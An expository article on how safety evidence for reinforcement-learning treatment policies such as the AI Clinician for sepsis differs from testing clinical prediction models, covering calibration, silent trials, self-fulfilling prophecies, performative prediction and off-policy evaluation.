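# Safety evidence for reinforcement-learning systems that treat patients, and why testing a prediction model is different

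## How prediction models are tested, and what a treatment policy adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose a sequence of actions that earns the most reward over time. In medicine, researchers have applied it to sepsis treatment, mechanical ventilation, blood glucose control and health messages on phones. Most medical AI systems are simpler prediction models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a disease now or will have some event later, and leave the choice of treatment to others. Researchers have established methods for testing prediction models, and these methods work because the patient's record eventually shows whether the predicted outcome happened. Researchers can't rely on this check when they test a system that chooses treatments.

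Sepsis, which is organ failure from infection, illustrates the difference. It affected about 250,000 people a year in the United Kingdom before the covid-19 pandemic, and 48,000 of them died, according to MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, a copy of a study registration. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics. To keep blood flowing to the organs, they also give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The right amount of each for a particular patient is very uncertain.

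Suppose a woman is in intensive care with pneumonia and her blood pressure is falling. Two programs process her electronic record. An alarm outputs the probability that she will deteriorate in the next few hours, and an adviser recommends a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor every four hours. An example of an alarm is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which about 2,000 health workers at five Johns Hopkins sites used in more than 760,000 patient encounters, according to Scientific American. An example of an adviser is the AI Clinician, from a team at Imperial College London and its collaborators.

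### Testing the alarm

The basic test needs only old records. Developers train the alarm on some patients, then run the finished alarm on held-out patients and compare its predictions with their known outcomes. No patient may appear in both groups. If information from training gets into the test, a fault called data leakage, the alarm will usually look better than it is.

Two properties matter most in the comparison. Discrimination is how well the predictions separate patients who had the outcome from patients who did not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the alarm gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed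 frequencies. Of every hundred patients to whom the alarm assigned a 20% risk, about twenty should deteriorate. An alarm can do well on one property and badly on the other. If a programming error halved every risk, the AUROC would stay the same because the ranking of patients would not change, but the risks shown to the doctor would all be wrong.

Testing a model on held-out patients from the same hospital is only internal validation. External validation uses patients who played no part in development, ideally from other hospitals with different equipment and practices, and models can perform much worse on them. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that when outside researchers checked the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that many American hospitals had adopted, it missed two of every three patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%), and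 roughly seven of every eight alerts were false (a positive predictive value of 12%). Regulators expect more than a single good number. Saria, a representative of Bayesian Health, whose sepsis alarm the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared, told MedCity News (2026) that the company spent years working with the agency on the definition of sepsis, validation across different hospitals and populations, missed cases, alert fatigue, and monitoring after sale.

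Two documents set the current standards for studies of prediction models. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that such a study should report, whether the model is a regression or a neural network. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging whether to believe the study. It has 16 questions about how the model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated, covering the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Both documents treat a validation result as specific to the population and setting tested. Collins and colleagues write, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model," and prefer the word "evaluation". Both documents define performance as a relation between the model's estimates and the observed outcomes.

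Before clinicians see a model's alarms, a careful hospital first tests it in a silent deployment (also called a silent trial or shadow mode), in which the model runs on live patients but the people treating them cannot see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports how this step exposed a failure in a model that read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which children had an obstruction that would need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images, but fell to 0.50 when it ran silently in the clinic on 523 kidneys from August to December 2020. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was zero, which means the model labelled every kidney as obstructed.

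The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but correcting for age and side barely improved the model's performance. The main cause of the problem was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a further silent run of 711 kidneys. No surgeon had seen the predictions, so they harmed no patients and could not influence the surgeons' decisions, which served as the outcome.

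Silent trials are often less rigorous than this example. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and her colleagues, found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported AUROC and similar technical measures, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians at the site had confirmed. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet, though a project led from Adelaide University is writing some. The method is still sound for testing an alarm, because the hospital can compare the alarm's forecast with what happens to the patient without it.

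### How the adviser chooses a dose

Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, describe the move from prediction to reinforcement learning as a shift from "what will happen" to "what should be done". These questions are easy to confuse when they concern the same treatment. One early project, described in the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, used the first day of data from 3,014 intensive-care patients to predict how much fluid each would require on the second day. Its predictions were right 77.8% of the time. But a database can only record the fluid that clinicians gave, so such a model can predict very accurately what doctors will do without showing whether they should do it.

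In a system that recommends treatment, a state is a summary of what the record shows about the patient at a decision point. The AI Clinician's states are based on 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and earlier treatment. An action is a treatment choice. For this system, it is one of five dose levels of fluid combined with one of five dose levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions every four hours. A reward is the number the system learns to maximise, in this case a bonus if the patient survives and an equal penalty if the patient dies. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. A trajectory is one patient's recorded sequence of states, actions and outcomes.

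Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the standard definition of how good a policy is. The value of a policy π for a patient who starts in state s is the reward that patient can expect to collect if every later action follows π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and the reward is 100 for survival, −100 for death and 0 for everything else. A policy under which 90% of patients survive then has a value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100, or 80.

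In that scheme the reward comes only once, at the end. The AI Clinician's records cover up to 72 hours per patient, which allows about eighteen dosing decisions, and a patient may die weeks after the last of them. The records don't show which decision mattered. The learning algorithm first estimates from the records how often patients in a given state who received a given dose moved to each other state. It then handles the delayed reward by working backwards, giving a high value to states that often lead straight to survival, a somewhat lower value to states that often lead to those, and so on back to the first hours. In each state, the policy picks the dose with the highest expected value.

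People choose the reward that a treatment policy learns to maximize, and a bad choice can cause harm that more data won't fix. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system rewarded only for reaching blood-pressure targets. It may learn to give far too much vasopressor, which raises blood pressure but harms the patient in the long run. Developers of a sepsis alarm face a milder version of this problem when they decide what counts as sepsis, because a poor definition makes the forecast worse but doesn't directly set a dose.

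The AI Clinician learned from records of other people's decisions. Textbook reinforcement learning works by interaction: the system acts, observes the result and adjusts. It must also explore, which means sometimes taking an action it does not currently rate as best in order to learn the effect. The simplest method picks the apparently best action most of the time and, with a small fixed probability, a random one. Random vasopressor doses would be unacceptable in intensive care, so most medical systems learn from records and, if they are ever used on patients, follow a fixed policy. Exploration is easier to justify with phone messages, because a badly timed reminder to take a walk does little harm. Researchers on the HeartSteps project, which promotes physical activity, helped to establish trials that randomise the same person repeatedly, at each moment when a message might be sent.

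Systems also differ in how much they do without a human. An advisory system recommends a dose, which a doctor may accept, change, delay or ignore, so the patient's treatment follows a joint policy of program and doctor. A messaging system reaches the patient directly, but the patient decides what to do. A controller attached to an insulin pump sets the dose itself. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that we should require more evidence the more immediate and irreversible a system's actions are. That seems right, and it means that no single standard of proof fits all reinforcement learning in healthcare.

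### The missing outcome

At eight in the morning, the doctor treating the woman with pneumonia gives her a litre of fluid and no vasopressor. She dies nine days later. The alarm had put her risk at 70%, and her death counts as one observation in scoring its predictions. Nobody consulted the adviser, which would have recommended less fluid and a low dose of vasopressor. With that treatment she might have lived, or she might have died sooner, but her record contains only the outcome of the treatment she received.

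Let Y(a) be a patient's outcome if she receives treatment a. Each patient has one such outcome for every possible treatment, but the record contains only the outcome of the treatment she received. That is enough to test the alarm, but testing the adviser requires the outcome of the treatment its policy would have chosen, which is missing whenever the doctor chose a different one.

More data of the same kind will not show what would have happened to patients under treatments they did not receive. The AI Clinician's developers built it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the country. That scale would be impressive for an alarm, but all of those patients received the treatment their clinicians chose. External validation, which exposed the Epic alarm's weaknesses, can test whether a treatment adviser's model of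 patients carries over to another hospital, but it cannot supply the outcomes of treatments that were not given. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that AUROC measures a predictive task and is disconnected from the effect of using the model to intervene.

One way around this is to look only at patients whose doctors happened to choose the treatment the adviser would have recommended. The AI Clinician's developers made a similar comparison, which the study registration cites. Mortality was lowest where the clinicians' doses matched the recommended ones, and rose as the doses moved further from them. This is encouraging, but the patients whose doses matched may also have been easier to treat. Doctors give unusual doses to unusual patients, often for reasons the database doesn't record. Gottesman and colleagues describe the same problem with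 the timing of fluids. Severely ill patients may get fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse, so a naive analysis would conclude that early fluids are harmful.

The problem gets worse as treatment involves more decisions. Suppose a policy and the doctors agree on 90% of individual decisions, which would be remarkable, and that each decision is independent. The chance that they agree on all of eighteen decisions is 0.9^18, or about 15%. The other 85% of patients received a different course of treatment from the one the policy would have chosen. Off-policy evaluation methods try to estimate a new policy's results from such data, but they can only fill the gap with assumptions, and much of the dispute is about whether those assumptions hold.

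### Doses change the patient

The adviser's recommendations can also change the patient's later condition, and this would set it apart from the alarm even if the first dose were easy to judge. If the adviser recommends a poor dose at eight and the patient receives it, her condition at noon is partly a result of that dose, whereas a poor forecast from the alarm has no effect on her if nobody acts on it.

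Suppose the vasopressor dose was a little too high. At noon the patient's blood pressure looks fine, but the drug is holding it up while her organs get less blood than they need. The doctors in the records seldom brought a patient with her history into this condition, so the adviser has few cases from which to estimate the best next dose, and its estimate is more likely to be wrong. If it is wrong, by four o'clock she will be in a condition that is even rarer in the records, where larger errors are likely.

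Zhao distinguishes prediction models from policies by how they need to generalise. A prediction model needs to stay accurate in a new population. A policy that does so can still be inaccurate in the states that patients reach after it has changed their treatment. The further a policy departs from existing practice, the more of it remains untested. The AI Clinician departs considerably, since patients in its test data received vasopressors 17% of the time but would have received them 30% of the time had clinicians followed its recommendations.

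### A silent run of the adviser

Silent deployment was the last check on the alarm before anyone used it, and the adviser can be tested the same way. Imperial College London registered a silent-deployment study of the AI Clinician at two National Health Service trusts in London. The registered measures cover how the system runs and how doctors judge its doses. The team would record how often the necessary data fields were available, how long the system took to respond and how often it froze. Evaluating doctors would state what dose they would give, before and after seeing the AI dose, and rate the AI dose on a scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". According to the registration of a follow-up study, reproduced by Syfrah, these evaluators were off-duty intensive-care clinicians looking at batches of patient data.

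A silent run would catch a fault like the image-format one in the kidney model, and a senior doctor would notice a dose that was ten times too high. The team also planned to collect data on organ function and mortality, but those outcomes result from the doses that the duty doctors gave. Because the output stays hidden, no patient gets the recommended dose unless the doctor independently chooses it, and no patient enters the states that a series of recommended doses would produce. Hiding the output protects the test of the alarm, but it leaves untested the most important thing about the adviser, which is how its recommended doses affect patients.

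That leaves agreement with clinicians, which is a poor stand-in for safety. Much of this agreement can be trivial. In the AI Clinician's test data, the vasopressor dose that patients received was very close to the recommended one 58% of the time. But clinicians gave no vasopressor 83% of the time and the policy would have given none 70% of the time, so both must have chosen none at least 53% of the time. They could therefore have agreed on an actual dose at most 5% of the time. Clinicians also disagree with one another. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, found that doctors given the same information about a patient prescribed widely different doses, and that in 105 of 228 trials they changed their prescription after seeing what the AI suggested. Any benefit from an AI adviser must come from the cases where it disagrees with the doctor,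 but those are also the cases where it can do harm, and a silent run cannot show which disagreements would help patients and which would harm them.

According to MedPath, the Imperial team's next planned study would put the AI Clinician at the bedside in four intensive-care units to see whether doctors could use it in real time. This would prepare for a large randomised trial to test whether patients do better with it.

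People who work on these systems hold five broad views about how to fill the gap. Some say prediction models pose the same problem, because an alarm also changes treatment once doctors act on it. Others think researchers can test a policy on past records, with the right statistics, before using it on any patient. A third group would rule out unsafe actions by design, whatever the policy has learned, and a fourth would let the policy learn on patients inside a carefully designed experiment. The strictest view is that only a randomised trial of the whole system in use, including the doctors, is enough. They disagree on three questions of fact: whether clinical records contain what an evaluation needs, whether estimates from records agree with later trials, and whether any kind of evidence remains valid once the policy or medical practice changes.

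## The view that prediction models pose the same problem

The alarm had no effect on the woman with pneumonia because nobody acted on its forecast. But hospitals install alarms so that people will act on them. If an alert leads a doctor to start antibiotics an hour earlier, it has changed the patient's treatment and perhaps her outcome, just as a recommended dose would. Some researchers therefore think the contrast between prediction models and treatment policies is exaggerated. They argue that a prediction model in use is an intervention, and that its accuracy can't show whether using it is safe.

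Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the most precise version of this argument. They start from the way hospitals often use prediction models, which is to write a threshold into a treatment protocol. Let f(x) be the predicted probability of an outcome for a patient with characteristics x, and let λ be the threshold. The rule is then

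$$\pi_f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) > \lambda \\ 0 & \text{if } f(x) \le \lambda \end{cases}$$

where 1 means that the patient gets the treatment and 0 means that she does not. This is a policy in the same sense as the AI Clinician's, except that the developers of f only tried to predict well and never compared the actions.

### An accurate model that harms patients

In the paper's main example, a hypothetical cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. The centre decides to keep radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, assuming the side effects are justifiable for them. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so their predicted survival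 is lower, and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit and gives it to those who don't.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The AUROC measures how well the model separates survivors from non-survivors, and for a model with only two possible outputs it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. While the centre treats everyone, 60 of the 100 survivors have slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 100 patients who die have fast-growing ones, so the AUROC is 0.60. After the centre adopts the model, 60 of the 80 survivors have slow-growing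 tumours and 80 of the 120 patients who die have fast-growing ones, so the AUROC rises to 0.71 even though 20 more patients die.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old policy. They study a simple setting with one yes-or-no treatment and two groups of patients, in which the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. They prove that a model will be self-fulfilling if the hospital reserves the treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome and the treatment harms neither group. Such a model is also harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone and the treatment helps the patients who now lose it. The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy on old records, so even an excellent external validation can't rule out this harm. In their simulations,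 which did not require extreme treatment effects, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC.

A change in AUROC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Whom the hospital treats now | Whom it treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
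| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

A sepsis alarm is closest to the case in the last row. It prompts doctors to give high-risk patients treatment they would otherwise have gone without. If the treatment works, fewer of them deteriorate and the AUROC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a low AUROC may sometimes have this cause, and they cite the external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model as a result to reconsider. But the effect probably explains little of that model's poor sensitivity. The model identified 33 of every 100 patients who developed sepsis. For its true sensitivity to be 80%, its alerts would have to have prevented 235 cases for every 100 that occurred, which is hard to believe.

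### How retraining can hide the harm

A check of calibration would have exposed the radiotherapy model. Patients with fast-growing tumours had a predicted survival of 40%, and after deployment only 20% of them survived. The proof in the 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam and colleagues shows where such a gap comes from. Let μ₀(x) be the outcome rate in group x under the old policy π₀, and μ_f(x) the rate once the model is in use. Let Y₁ and Y₀ be a patient's outcomes with and without treatment. Then

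$$\mu_f(x) - \mu_0(x) = \left(\pi_f(x) - \pi_0(x)\right)\left(p(Y_1 = 1 \mid x) - p(Y_0 = 1 \mid x)\right)$$

The first factor on the right is the change in treatment, and the second is the effect of treatment. If a model is well calibrated on old records and stays well calibrated in use, the left side is zero for every group. Either the group's treatment did not change, or the change made no difference to the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

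That conclusion is a little too strong, because it concerns only the outcome that the model predicts. If the centre had instead stopped treating the slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, the model would have stayed calibrated, and 100 patients would have avoided side effects without reducing their chance of survival. But if an alarm is meant to prevent the event it predicts, perfect calibration after deployment suggests that it isn't preventing any of those events.

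When calibration slips, developers often retrain the model on recent patients. The theory of performative prediction describes where this can lead. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome that it is a prediction of. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers normally look for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. If predictions are performative, the population depends on the model, and the quantity to minimise becomes the performative risk:

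$$PR(\theta) = E_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z; \theta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes once that model is in use, and ℓ for the error on one person, Z. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on data from its own deployment produces the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model has only a small effect on the population.

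The radiotherapy model would become stable after one round of retraining. The new version would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre would go on withholding radiotherapy, and 20% would survive. The model would be well calibrated and have a higher AUROC than the original, but twenty extra patients would die in every further group of 200. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because data collected under such a model do not contradict it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

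Performative risk measures prediction error, so a low value doesn't show whether patients are better off. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) point out in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues also leaves out the case in which nobody deploys a model. It therefore can't define the effect of deploying one, which a hospital needs to know.

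*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same cycle could arise in intensive care. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers it only to patients whose predicted survival is at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model predicts 0% for patients like this one. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't tell from its data whether it would now save them.

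Some patients in this position would have died even with ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. The hospital can't tell which kind it has, because both leave the same record of a patient who did not get ECMO and died. The outcome with ECMO is missing, so the prediction model has the same problem that makes a treatment policy hard to test.

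### Alarms that look worse because they work

Evaluators face a different problem when an alarm helps patients, because preventing the predicted events makes the alarm look less accurate. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated clinicians who responded to a model's alerts and prevented some of these events. When the probability of intervention rose by 0.16, the observed figures understated the model's sensitivity by about 40% and its positive predictive value by about 65%, in relative terms, although the model itself had not become worse. A hospital that relied on these figures might abandon a useful alarm.

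Ansari and colleagues propose a correction. Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert and 20 of them deteriorate, so the observed positive predictive value is 20%. If treatment prompted by the alerts saved another 20 from deteriorating, the true value is 40%. The hospital can't count the second 20, so it has to estimate that number from the treatment's effect. The estimate assumes no unmeasured confounding, meaning that the record contains every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which nobody can verify from the record itself. This strongly supports the view that the two kinds of system pose the same problem, since even measuring the accuracy of a working alarm can require an untestable assumption about treatment effects.

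Retraining can also make a model actually worse. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises a simulation, based on 130,000 critical care admissions, of models that predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. A mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. A mortality model created after a kidney-injury model was already in use lost 8% to 15%. When both models were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The size of these simulated losses depends on the researchers' assumptions about how clinicians respond and how well treatment works. The researchers recommended that hospitals record when predictions influence decisions, because most remedies need that information.

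Joshi and colleagues argue that developers should plan for this from the start by beginning with the patient outcome they hope to improve, working back to the decision that a prediction should change, and then estimating the effect of changing it. In practice, this means applying off-policy evaluation to old records, running a silent trial, conducting a randomised trial where possible, and monitoring patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy after launch.

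One example in the paper is a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a test that is done ten times as often as an echocardiogram and costs a twentieth as much. Developers can check the model's output only in patients who also had an echocardiogram. If a hospital runs the model only on patients whose doctors have already ordered an echocardiogram, it may prevent unnecessary scans but won't find patients whose doctors have missed the disease. If the hospital runs it on everyone who has an electrocardiogram, the positive predictive value measured in patients who had both tests may not hold, because the disease is not equally common in the two groups. The evidence needed therefore depends on how the hospital uses the model. Van Amsterdam co-wrote both this paper and the one by Balcarcel and colleagues, so the two papers' agreement with his own work is not independent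 support.

### What remains different

These arguments show that a prediction model used to guide treatment, like a treatment policy, needs evidence about how patients fare when it is used. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best evidence would come from a trial that randomly chooses which caregivers get the model. But the two kinds of system differ in how much developers can learn before such a trial.

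A silent trial can test a forecast separately from its use. It would not have revealed the problem with the radiotherapy model, which was accurate under the old policy, but it did reveal that the kidney model failed on a new image format. The treatment adviser has no equivalent check, since a silent run can't show the effects of its doses. The self-fulfilling argument doesn't apply to the kidney model, because the model's output can't change whether an infant's kidney is obstructed. The argument mainly concerns forecasts of events that treatment can still change. Balcarcel and colleagues accept that causal methods may be unnecessary for a model that only estimates risk. They see a danger when a prediction influences treatment, especially when the outcome comes long after the prediction.

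An alarm also leaves the choice of treatment to a person. A doctor who sees a high risk score can examine the patient, then choose among several treatments or decide to do nothing. This gives some protection, though a fixed rule such as the 10% cut-off for ECMO removes most of it. The doctor's freedom to choose also makes the intervention harder to define. The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends that researchers specify the action an alert should trigger, because the alert's effect depends on that action. The same alarm could help patients in a hospital where it prompts a bedside examination and harm them in one where it prompts a large dose of fluid.

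Prediction models and dosing policies also involve different claims. *From algorithms to action* (2022) criticises the traditional idea that estimating treatment effects is causal and prediction is not, arguing that choosing the best treatment is always a causal question. That is right about choosing a treatment, but a forecast can be true even when acting on it is harmful, as the radiotherapy example shows. A dosing policy rests on the causal claim that its doses will lead to a higher expected reward than the alternatives. If that claim is true, following the policy will help patients, at least as far as the reward reflects what matters to them. A hospital would therefore learn much more from confirming this claim than from confirming a forecast, but confirming it is also much harder.

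Perdomo and colleagues note that researchers can recast any performative prediction problem as reinforcement learning or as a contextual bandit, which involves one decision at a time. This supports the idea that the two problems are related. The greatest practical difference is the number of decisions. The proofs about self-fulfilling models cover a single decision to treat or not, which allows two courses of treatment. The AI Clinician has 25 possible actions at each of eighteen decisions, so it could in principle produce 25^18 courses, or about 10^25, and the effect of each dose may depend on the earlier ones. An alarm that recalculates a patient's risk every hour falls between these two cases, and Ansari and colleagues leave repeated predictions of this kind to future work.

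The adviser is easier to evaluate than the alarm in one respect. It specifies a dose for every state, so statisticians can at least attempt off-policy evaluation. They can't do this for an alarm until someone specifies what doctors will do when it goes off.

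## The view that past records can test a policy before patients meet it

Off-policy evaluation uses data that hospitals collected while doctors followed one policy to estimate how patients would do under another. Researchers who develop methods for this think a team should evaluate its policy this way before it affects any patient.

Their main argument is ethical. If a policy is dangerous and existing records could have shown it, a hospital that skips the check exposes patients to an avoidable risk. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, add that it is unethical to leave data unused that could improve patients' health. They compare dismissing the records to telling a clinician not to learn from colleagues. A second argument is practical. Developers usually train many versions of a policy, and Tang and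 Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that trying them all on real patients would be expensive and perhaps dangerous. A randomised trial can compare only a few policies, so developers need another way to choose which ones to include.

Some supporters claim only that records can rule out bad policies, while others claim that records can show a policy to be better than the doctors. Both claims, even the weaker one, depend on a reasonably precise estimate of how patients would fare under the policy. A team that can say only that between 50% and 100% of patients would survive under its policy has no grounds for adopting or rejecting it.

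### What has to be true of the records

Off-policy evaluation depends on three assumptions. The behaviour policy, π_b, is the way clinicians actually chose treatments, and π_e is the new policy being evaluated.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome of a patient who received treatment a is Y(a), the outcome she would have had if the policy had ordered that treatment. This can fail when one code covers several treatments. In sepsis research, developers commonly sort vasopressor doses into "none" and four groups of equal size. Gottesman and colleagues show that a few recorded doses are far larger than the rest, so the top group, level five, mixes fairly high doses with extreme ones. A recommendation of "level five" therefore does not specify a dose, and the outcomes recorded for it come from patients who received different doses.

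Overlap means that clinicians sometimes took each action the new policy might take in a given state. In symbols, π_b(a|s) must be above zero wherever π_e(a|s) is above zero, where π_b is the clinicians' policy and π_e is the new one. If no doctor ever withheld vasopressors from patients in a certain state, the records contain no outcomes for withholding them in that state.

The assumption of no unmeasured confounding can't be tested, and Ansari and colleagues needed the same assumption to correct an alarm's accuracy figures. It fails when a doctor notices mottled skin and raises the dose because of it, but doesn't chart the mottling. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) judges that the standard sepsis records probably violate the assumption.

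Even a complete record isn't enough if developers discard important information when they define the states. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters, treated each cluster as a state and learned a sepsis policy. They then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices. Much of what the policies recommended therefore depended on an arbitrary detail of the method, and when their recommendations conflicted, at most one could be best for the patient.

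### Reweighting the patients

The oldest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment was more likely under the new policy than under the clinicians. The probability of a whole trajectory τ under a policy π is

$$P_{\pi}(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{L} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here p(s₁) is the probability that a patient starts in state s₁, L is the number of decisions, and p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) is the probability that a patient in one state who gets a certain treatment moves to the next state. Now divide this probability under the new policy by the probability under the behaviour policy. The terms for the patient's physiology are the same in both, so they cancel:

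$$w(\tau) = \frac{P_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{P_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

This ratio is the importance weight. If G(τ) is the total reward in a trajectory, the value of the new policy is

$$V^{\pi_e} = \sum_{\tau} P_{\pi_e}(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \sum_{\tau} P_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,G(\tau) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i$$

The last expression uses only the n recorded patients. The method is attractive because statisticians don't have to model sepsis. They need only the probability of each treatment decision under the two policies. But the derivation depends on all three assumptions. The physiology terms cancel only if a recorded dose has the same effect whoever orders it and the state includes the doctor's reasons for choosing it. The division is impossible without overlap.

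In a hypothetical case with one decision, doctors gave a vasopressor to 20 of 100 patients in the same state, and 16 of those 20 survived. Of the 80 who got none, 56 survived. A new policy would give the drug to half of such patients at random. Each treated patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each untreated patient gets 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is (2.5 × 16 + 0.625 × 56)/100, or 75%. This is halfway between the 80% survival of the treated and the 70% of the untreated because the new policy would treat half the patients.

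The method becomes less precise as the number of decisions grows. Most learned policies are deterministic, recommending exactly one action in each state, so a patient whose doctor departed from the recommendation even once has a weight of zero. If the policy matches the clinicians' choice with probability 0.8 at each step, about 1.8% of patients (0.8^18) match throughout 18 steps, or 180 out of 10,000. If 80% of those 180 survive, the 95% confidence interval extends about six percentage points either way. If the probability of a match is 0.5, only 0.1% of patients match over just ten steps, which leaves about ten patients and an interval of roughly 25 points either way. Over 18 steps at that probability, a hospital would need about 260,000 patients to expect a single match.

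Gottesman and colleagues measured this loss in real sepsis records. Their test data held 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, against 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives the policy and the clinicians fewer chances to disagree. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients. No deterministic policy is closer to what the clinicians did, so 167 is about the most patients this method could have used from those records.

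### Effective sample size

Counting the patients with non-zero weights can be too generous, because one patient may have far more weight than the others. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965:

$$ESS = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

When 180 patients have equal weights and everyone else has a weight of zero, the formula gives an effective sample size of 180. If 50 patients each have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 50, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 2,550, so the effective sample size is 100²/2,550, or about 3.9. Those 51 patients provide about as much information as four patients with equal weights.

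A common remedy is to evaluate a softened policy, which follows the recommendation 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. Every patient then has some weight, though often very little. With 25 possible actions, each unrecommended one has a probability of 0.01/24, so a single mismatch typically makes the weight more than 2,000 times smaller. Softening therefore increases the number of non-zero weights much more than the effective sample size. Tang and Wiens say the softened policy's value is usually close enough to the original's. Over 18 decisions, though, about one patient in six would get at least one random dose.

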